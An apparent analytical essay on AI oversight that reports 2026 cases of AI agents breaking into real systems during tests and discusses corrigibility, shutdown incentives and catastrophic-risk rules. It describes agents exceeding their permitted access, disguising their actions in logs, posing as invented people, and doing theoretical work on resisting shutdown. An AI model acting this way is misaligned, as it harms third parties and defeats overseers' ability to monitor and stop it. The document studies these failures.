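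The question about feedback is the most revealing of the four. OpenAI had the essential information in May, but it did not reach the people making decisions in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Execution also failed, since the early July repair kept the agents off the internet for less than a day.

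METR's findings have limits. Its team spent six days on site, relied heavily on AI tools that it says were often unreliable, and mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Agents had also successfully disguised some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR assessed, so some of the evidence was false. These falsifications were small, but they show that an agent can tamper with the records its overseers depend on.

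### Three organisations and Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of the runs affected the same one.

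The models were again looking for hidden codes in practice exercises. Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the exercises had left the connection open. When the models came across real companies online, they treated the companies as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, a model called Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's working data. Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company. The model then used the security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

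The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It therefore took between 12 and 16 weeks to find the earliest ones. Anthropic had reached two victims by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry's security systems removed the malicious package, and the research model stopped by itself after its reasoning identified the target as real.

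Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, because the people in charge misunderstood the test environment and passed their mistake on to the models in their instructions. It describes what happened next less well. In all four runs with Opus 4.7, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. A malfunction gave the models access to real systems, but a better-aligned model would have stopped sooner.

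Only the most recent of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic is also judging its own product, though it was discussing an independent review with METR when it published the report.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

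Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned actions in a hacking exercise set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press one of the project's volunteers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The volunteer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment.

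On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The actions had begun on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited effects.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The internet access was meant for downloading tools, but the instructions did not rule out using it against outsiders. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Carlucci and colleagues identify the same mismatch between old safeguards and new capabilities in their coding agent. In some runs, an error also made the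 task seem unsolvable by legitimate means, but agents misbehaved in runs without the error too.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning.

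### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent was looking for public statistics on Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent then found a weakness in the site and obtained files that were not public. The files included no individual patient records.

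In this case the model was doing ordinary desk research, of the kind that many companies give to agents every day. In the other three, developers or testers had asked the models to break into something, and the models broke into the wrong target. The model in this case was still in training or evaluation, however, so the case does not show how often a released product would do the same.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents that became public on 23 November, dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI had noted it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, but did not email the Australian government until 10 September. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September.

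The agency that ran the website had apparently not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's search of past activity. By then the search covered 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. At least five Australian government sites were involved. TechRadar mentions crime maps, health surveys and bushfire records, and says OpenAI reported no access to individual medical or criminal records in the incidents it first disclosed.

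A notification does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in or did damage, but the figure of 100 organisations suggests that the well-known cases were not the only times OpenAI's agents went where they should not have.

### How severe and how persistent the cases were

The grades below are based on published accounts, and severity covers only the harm that occurred. The time before the operator noticed has its own column because a harm that is easy to stop can still last for months if nobody sees it.

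| Case | Severity | Persistence | Time before the operator noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Serious for one company, low for society | Moderate; agents regained internet access on the day of the repair | 8 days from the start of the attack; 54 from the first internet access | Many runs ended for unknown reasons; OpenAI stopped the rest |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Moderate for the victims, low for society | Low | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident | One model stopped itself; a registry removed the malicious package |
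| AISI's test runs | Very low; no real-world harm found | Low to moderate; later agents reused what an earlier one had left | Up to 3 days | AISI ended all runs within about an hour |
| Medicare portal | Very low; non-public files but no patient records | Low | Nearly 8 weeks | OpenAI found it in a later review |

All four would fall into deviation, the lowest grade of Stix and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers harms costing less than about $1.4 billion. The accounts describe stolen credentials, copied files and weeks of investigation, but they report no deaths or injuries and nothing that suggests losses on that scale. The organisations involved could repair most of the damage with the usual remedies, such as cancelling credentials and fixing the weaknesses, but they cannot make copied data secret again.

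Grading by outcome makes near misses look less serious than they were. If the volunteer in the AISI case had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached everyone who used the software. The severity grade would then have been higher, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

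The delays in detection are more worrying than the damage. The AISI case came to light within days because data leaving the system set off a general security alarm. The Anthropic and Medicare cases came to light only after somebody went back through old records. Anthropic began its search because Hugging Face had detected its own breach, and the search helped to expose breaches that other victims had missed. There may be more cases that nobody has looked for, so the known ones cannot show how common such behaviour is.

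All four also occurred in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company's production safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe. These claims are plausible, but both come from the developers. Weak safeguards during testing are also a concern because developers test their most capable models before release, when they know least about what those models can do.

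### The *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Their scenarios require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity to do so.

On the first condition, they reported that agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models had disabled monitoring or deceived people mainly in laboratory experiments, and their attempts usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Models could not combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world.

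The cases of 2026 have made part of this assessment out of date. Some of OpenAI's agents worked at the same problem for days, found new routes when old ones closed, and altered records of their own actions. An agent at AISI tried and failed to deceive real people over the internet. Some of these agents were not caught quickly. The capabilities that the report lists are mostly those of a single system, but the agents in the Hugging Face case achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

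The central judgement has held up better. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for situations in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and none of the four cases came close. A system capable of causing such a situation would also have to prevent people from taking countermeasures. In these cases, countermeasures worked once people understood what was happening. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and AISI needed about an hour to shut everything down. OpenAI's first repair failed, but its staff made it before they understood the problem. There were also signs of limited ability, as Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money during its run and all of them failed.

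The second condition is harder to assess. The agents broke rules to finish their tasks, and Anthropic says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, drifted from their tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. That is closer to what the report describes, but the purpose was still to pass a test.

The third condition was partly met, since the agents reached real systems on the internet. Some ran code on other companies' servers, but the models themselves appear to have stayed on computers that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI could switch off. The successful shutdowns are therefore good evidence about models running on such computers, but very little evidence about whether people could stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

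## The argument that loss of oversight is the central failure

The agents in the 2026 cases broke into real systems, but people could still stop them once they understood what was happening. If nobody had been able to, the same break-ins might have gone on for months. The case for treating loss of oversight as the central failure has five premises:

1. No known method removes every failure from an AI system.
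2. The harm from a failure grows with the time people take to notice it, decide what to do and stop it.
3. Noticing, deciding and stopping are what oversight consists of.
4. Losing oversight therefore removes the limit on every other failure at once.
5. A capable system with goals may have reason to avoid correction.

If these premises hold, a company needs safeguards for oversight itself, in addition to those against data leaks, bias and other particular failures.

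### Failures that testing misses

A test can reveal a fault only under the conditions the testers try. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

Even careful design does not guarantee that a system will pursue the goals its designers intended. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that the more complex a system's goals become, the less likely programmers are to specify them perfectly at the first attempt. They cite an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its solutions met the specification in a way the researchers had not wanted, by turning the tracks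 on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

This premise is easy to accept because conventional software has faults too, and the premise does not imply that AI failures are common or serious. But even rare failures become numerous when an agent is used at scale. An agent that makes one harmful mistake in a million actions will average ten a day if its copies carry out ten million actions a day.

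### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty automated order-routing program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The program was not an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

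The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so orders with that setting activated the old function on the missed server.

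The server then kept sending out small orders without checking whether it had already filled the customer's order. From 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading.

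Knight struggled at every step of its response. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function. The market did not open until 9:30, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position growing in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarm, did not display the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

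The company also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too.

If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the total is easy to calculate:

Harm = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

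At Knight's average rate of loss, a response completed in five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million. Delay is even more damaging if a harm spreads. A process that doubles every ten minutes is 16 times as large after 40 minutes, and half of that final size is added in the last ten.

Response time matters less when harm happens all at once, such as the deletion of a database, or when something else limits the loss, such as a prepaid budget that runs out. The premise is therefore true of continuing harms, but not of every failure.

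*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an article on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against treating the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The warning is fair, because an order about broken rules is better evidence of which safeguards Knight lacked than of how its staff saw their choices that morning. The figures still show how quickly a loss can grow while people are trying to fix the problem.

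### Can a machine do the overseeing?

The third premise is almost true by definition, given the parts of oversight described earlier. But a machine can carry out some of those parts, often faster than a person.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading before anyone had read an email.

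People would still have had to choose the limit, check that it worked, decide what to do after it stopped the router, and deal with any failure it did not cover. Automatic safeguards are best seen as part of human oversight as long as people can inspect and change them. If nobody can tell whether a safeguard still works, the company can rely only on past assurance that it did.

### Five safeguards and one monitoring channel

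Suppose a company protects a refund agent with five safeguards, each failing one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five will fail once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵).

Now suppose that all five get their information from the same activity log. The log is wrong or missing one time in 100, and then none of them works. When the log is correct, each still fails one time in ten. The chance that all five fail together is

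0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.01001

This is about one in 100, or a thousand times as high as before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the log, so adding more safeguards that read the same log hardly helps:

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Five independent safeguards | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five safeguards that rely on one log | About 1 in 100 |
| Ten safeguards that rely on the same log | About 1 in 100 |
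| Five that rely on the log, plus one that does not | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Five that rely on a log that fails only 1 time in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

One safeguard that doesn't use the log, such as a bank's own limit on payments, therefore does more good than five more that use it.

Knight's safeguards had a similar weakness. Its customer interface, order management system and system for filling orders internally all checked for erroneous orders. But customers' orders passed through these checks before they reached the router, so the checks could not catch errors that the router introduced. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

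The fourth premise is too strong. Losing oversight does not disable a bank's payment limit or give an agent a password it never had. Outsiders may also have their own defences, as Hugging Face did when it detected its break-in and cancelled the stolen credentials. It would be more accurate to say that losing oversight removes the limit on every failure whose safeguards depend on that oversight. How many failures this covers depends on how the company has built its systems.

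Even in this version, losing oversight causes no harm on its own. The expected harm is how often failures occur multiplied by how much harm they do each minute and how long they last, so a company could offset a slower response by making its system more reliable. The best reasons for giving oversight special importance are that a failure may last indefinitely if nobody can stop the system, and that oversight can help against failures nobody predicted, whereas somebody has to think of a particular failure before building a safeguard against it.

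### Why a system might avoid correction

The first four premises apply to a faulty order router as well as to an AI agent. The fifth applies only to systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Such a system might interfere with oversight if doing so would help it reach that goal.

The underlying idea, called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that efficient goal-directed systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nick Bostrom later restated the argument and combined it with the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.

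According to this argument, a system can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not fear death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If an agent's only goal is to deliver coffee and someone switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive, so avoiding the switch raises its chance of success.

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such a system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken safety measure, or at least report the fault, and any new systems it creates must be corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because designers can aim for a system that stays open to correction without first specifying all of human value.

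Corrigibility is hard to build even in a simple case. Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 points to it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, or it can provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent. Either kind of interference takes effort, which reduces the value of its work to 95 points. The designers have to choose how many points the agent receives for shutting down when somebody presses the button.

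| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | **95** | 54.5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 110 | 95 | **144.5** |

An agent that maximises its points disables the button if shutdown is worth 50 points and provokes people to press it if shutdown is worth 150. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, such an agent tries to prevent shutdown when the reward for it is too low and to cause shutdown when the reward is too high. They warn that if the reward is too high and the agent cannot press the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm to persuade people to press it.

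In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 75 and about 100.7 points. Designers would therefore need a good estimate of the work's value to the agent, which could change with every task. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes the incentive to steer towards either, but it also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button.

Penalising deception may not work either, because the agent could look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition does not cover. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

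### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different approach, modelling a robot that aims to benefit a human but is uncertain what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot can take an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Only the human knows which value is correct.

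- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Switching off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human approves the action only if it is good.

The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[value of deferring] − max{E[value of acting], 0}

Here Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always makes the right choice, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot lets the human use the switch because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

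If the robot is certain that the action is good, it has nothing to learn, and Δ falls to zero. Any chance that the human will wrongly reject the action then makes deferring worse than acting. Mistakes matter in less extreme cases too. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at the same rate whether the action is good or bad:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who makes no errors | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring | What the robot does instead |
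|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | About 43% | Switches itself off |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | About 2% | Acts without asking |

An uncertain robot should therefore defer even to a person with rather poor judgment, and switch itself off if that judgment is too poor. A confident robot stops deferring at a much lower rate of human error and acts alone, which is reasonable if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But people most need to be able to stop a robot that is confident and wrong, and such a robot has the least incentive to let them.

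*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant that is 90 per cent sure its user would like an expensive hotel, where the possible benefit is much larger than the possible loss. If the chance that the user's answer is misleading exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. The answer could be misleading because the assistant mishears it, or because the user is lying or mistaken about her own wishes.

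The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Neth replies that designers would instead have to give the system the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. He adds that a system designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes avoid new information, because the information could mislead it.

The incentive can disappear even if the human makes no mistakes, because the robot may know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

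| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0. The best arrangement bypasses the human half the time, even though the assistant and the human have the same goal and both reason perfectly.

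If the assistant could tell the human everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to the human. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. A company therefore cannot assume that every extra report from an agent will strengthen oversight.

For the robot to defer, asking must also reduce the payoff by little or nothing. In the first worked case, the robot would still defer if asking reduced the payoff by 5, but not if it reduced it by 7. When the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it won't defer if the reduction is above 0.2. A refund agent that had to wait an hour for each approval would face such a reduction thousands of times a day.

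The most demanding assumption is that the system's goal is to benefit the human. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that is uncertain about its goal but resolves the uncertainty with a flawed rule that tells it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the system treats human objections as evidence that its goal may be wrong. The off-switch game shows that deference can be rational, but an actual system may still not defer.

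### How strong the tendency is

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports confident predictions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but would not guarantee those choices. The paper concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's strength as well as its direction.

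A system may also have several goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of them without serving them as a whole. For example, avoiding shutdown might help a coding agent finish a program but would conflict with a goal of following its user's instructions. Whether the agent resists depends on how much weight each goal has, which the general argument doesn't specify.

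The inference from avoiding correction to catastrophe needs even more support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue some power from the much stronger claim that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people sometimes seek money, for example, but very few try to take over a country. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, thinks the possibility deserves study but guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

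It is also unclear how well current models fit the theory. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The OpenAI agents disguised some of their actions in 2026, which is evidence that systems can interfere with oversight while pursuing a task, but weak evidence that they have a general drive to survive.

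These doubts seriously weaken the claim that capable AI systems will probably seize control. They weaken the fifth premise much less, because it is only that a system may have reason to avoid correction. Even a weak tendency to avoid correction would matter at scale. If one run in 10,000 included an attempt to mislead a monitor, a company with a million runs a day would face about 100 attempts daily. Many safeguards can depend on the same monitor, so one successful attempt could disable several of them.

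A company therefore has good reason to protect its monitoring and shutdown mechanisms from the system they are meant to oversee, even if it thinks deliberate resistance is unlikely. The same protections would help against a malfunction that damaged the logs.

### Weapons, bad overseers and imperfect control

Misuse can be catastrophic even when the person using the system keeps full oversight of it. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a nerve agent can read every answer and stop the model at any time. The developer may lack oversight of the conversation, and better monitoring might let it block the request. But even a developer that sees the request could mistake it for legitimate research. Once the terrorist has the instructions, switching off the model will not take them back.

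Calling every such case a loss of oversight by society would stretch the term to cover almost any crime. Bengio and colleagues more helpfully list malicious use separately from malfunctions, the category that includes loss of control. The objection refutes the claim that loss of oversight is central to all catastrophic risk, but leaves open the narrower claim that it is central to harm from a system's own uncontrolled behaviour.

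Another objection is that human overseers make mistakes. In the first worked case, an overseer who errs one time in ten reduces the value of deferring from 6 to 4.6, which is still far better than acting without asking. Occasional random errors are therefore tolerable. Severe automation bias is worse. If the overseer approves everything, deferring is worth −2, the same as having no overseer and less than switching the system off. Oversight is useful only to the extent that the overseer approves good actions and rejects bad ones.

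Overseers can also abuse their power. Bales notes that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power from everyone else. A system that never refused an order would make this easier. He also observes that a cruel dictator losing control over society is different from a democracy losing it, so it matters who is in charge.

One response is to separate the power to stop a system from the power to direct it. A regulator who can halt an agent but cannot give it orders has fewer ways to misuse it, though a needless halt could also do great harm. Requiring two people from different organisations to approve dangerous commands would also limit abuse, but it would slow the response. This objection is a good reason to place limits on overseers, but a much weaker reason to let a system decide when to ignore them, because nobody can reliably make it ignore only the bad ones.

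Finally, some critics argue that people never had control of complex systems and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues respond that control comes in degrees. A bank may control its own trading software even though nobody controls the whole stock market. Losing the ability to stop that software would still be a real loss, even if the bank's control was never complete.

The critics have a point about systems that people cannot safely turn off, such as an agent that balances a city's power supply. But people can sometimes stop a system without understanding or controlling every part of it. Knight's router had contained the unused code for nine years, and Knight's engineers did not know what was wrong when the market opened. Disconnecting the router a few minutes later would still have prevented most of the unwanted trades.

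## Whether the line between ordinary and catastrophic risk holds

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a piece of unused code, a very ordinary software fault. Leakage, bias and drift are types of failure, while "catastrophic" describes how large a harm is and how hard it is to undo, so one event can be both a data leak and a catastrophe.

### Drifting forecasts and leaked weights

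Suppose an AI model forecasts evening electricity demand, and the grid operator keeps 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case the forecast is too low. The model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts. Demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve on about one evening in 2,300. Over the next few years, households buy electric cars, and the model, trained on older data, begins to underestimate demand by 300 megawatts on average. The reserve now falls short on about one evening in 100.

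When a power grid operator's forecasts drift, it can usually prevent a wider failure by cutting off a few districts for an hour. If it reacts too slowly, overloaded lines may shut down one after another until a whole country loses power in midwinter. A clothing retailer whose forecasts drifted just as far would score the same on a drift index, but it would be left with unsold coats.

Replacing people with a more accurate AI system does not necessarily reduce this danger. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that an AI system can make fewer mistakes than people and still cause larger accidents if one failure brings down an interconnected system instead of a single component.

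Leaked model weights are a similar case. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer cannot monitor or switch off the copies, and whoever holds them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. No known catastrophe followed, probably because the model could do little that was dangerous. A similar leak could be disastrous if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

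California's SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Because the law classifies the theft by its consequences, the label may not apply until long after anyone could have recovered the weights.

Drift appears on lists of both ordinary and catastrophic risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include "model and behavior drift" among their seven indicators of loss of control, meaning that a model's alignment gradually weakens as a company deploys and updates it. They connect this drift with systems that might change their own design or training. The sepsis model that sent too many alerts during the pandemic had drifted only in the statistical sense. A company that tracks only accuracy could miss a loss of alignment, since a model can become less aligned even as its accuracy improves.

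### Two benefit scandals and a worldwide outage

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. The authority also demanded back entire benefits over small paperwork errors, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

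The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000, or at least €900 million in total. Money could not repair all the harm. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had taken 1,115 children from affected families into care between 2015 and 2020, although the count does not show how many would have gone into care anyway. The model was only one cause of the scandal, alongside a harsh law and officials who applied it harshly.

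Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used simpler software. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although the benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, the student's income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that the agency overpaid the student by A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student receives a demand for A$2,275 but owes nothing.

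In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Both schemes had only nominal human oversight. Dutch officials reviewed the cases but could not judge the scores. The Australian agency had removed most manual checks and left people to disprove their debts. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Both systems stayed within the limits set by ministers and senior officials, who could have stopped either one at any time. Better control over the software would have done little to help the victims, because the people who ran it were causing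 the harm.

The outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike was the opposite in almost every respect. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to computers running its software. The update made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed the computers and crashed them again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and restoring 99 per cent of the affected computers took about ten days.

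Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion, so it could not have covered those losses from a year's revenue.

| Case | Scale | Did it involve AI? | Could people stop it? | Lasting harm |
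|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 30,000 parents | Partly | Yes, but they let it run for years | Severe for many families |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people; A$1.76 billion claimed | No | Yes, but they let it run for over four years | Severe for some; the government refunded the money |
| CrowdStrike outage | 8.5 million computers; an estimated $5.4 billion in losses | No | Yes, in 78 minutes, though repairs took days | Mostly limited to lost time and money |

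None of these cases would count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, because no frontier model was involved. If the law covered all software, CrowdStrike's losses would be more than five times the financial threshold. Robodebt's unlawful claims also totalled more than US$1 billion, but the money collected did not, and a court would have to decide whether hundreds of thousands of notices were a "single incident". The CrowdStrike outage cost the most of the three but probably did the least lasting damage, so a definition that requires harm to be both very large and hard to undo fits none of them well.

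### The case for separate rules

People who want separate rules for catastrophic risk can accept that any type of failure might cause a catastrophe. They argue that the usual remedies stop working when the harm is very large, because there may be no second chance and the company cannot pay for the damage. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety because they face pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause.

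This argument is strong because it does not depend on a forecast about AI. It justifies duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as proving that a shutdown procedure works, because penalties afterwards would be too late and too small.

It is difficult to decide which risks belong in the catastrophic class. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds and saw anonymised feedback between rounds. According to TechTarget, the experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continued. Even with better safeguards, five types stayed above 10 per cent, including inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the centralisation of power. If all 18 types belong in the catastrophic class, it covers three-quarters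 of the types studied and is hardly distinct from AI risk in general.

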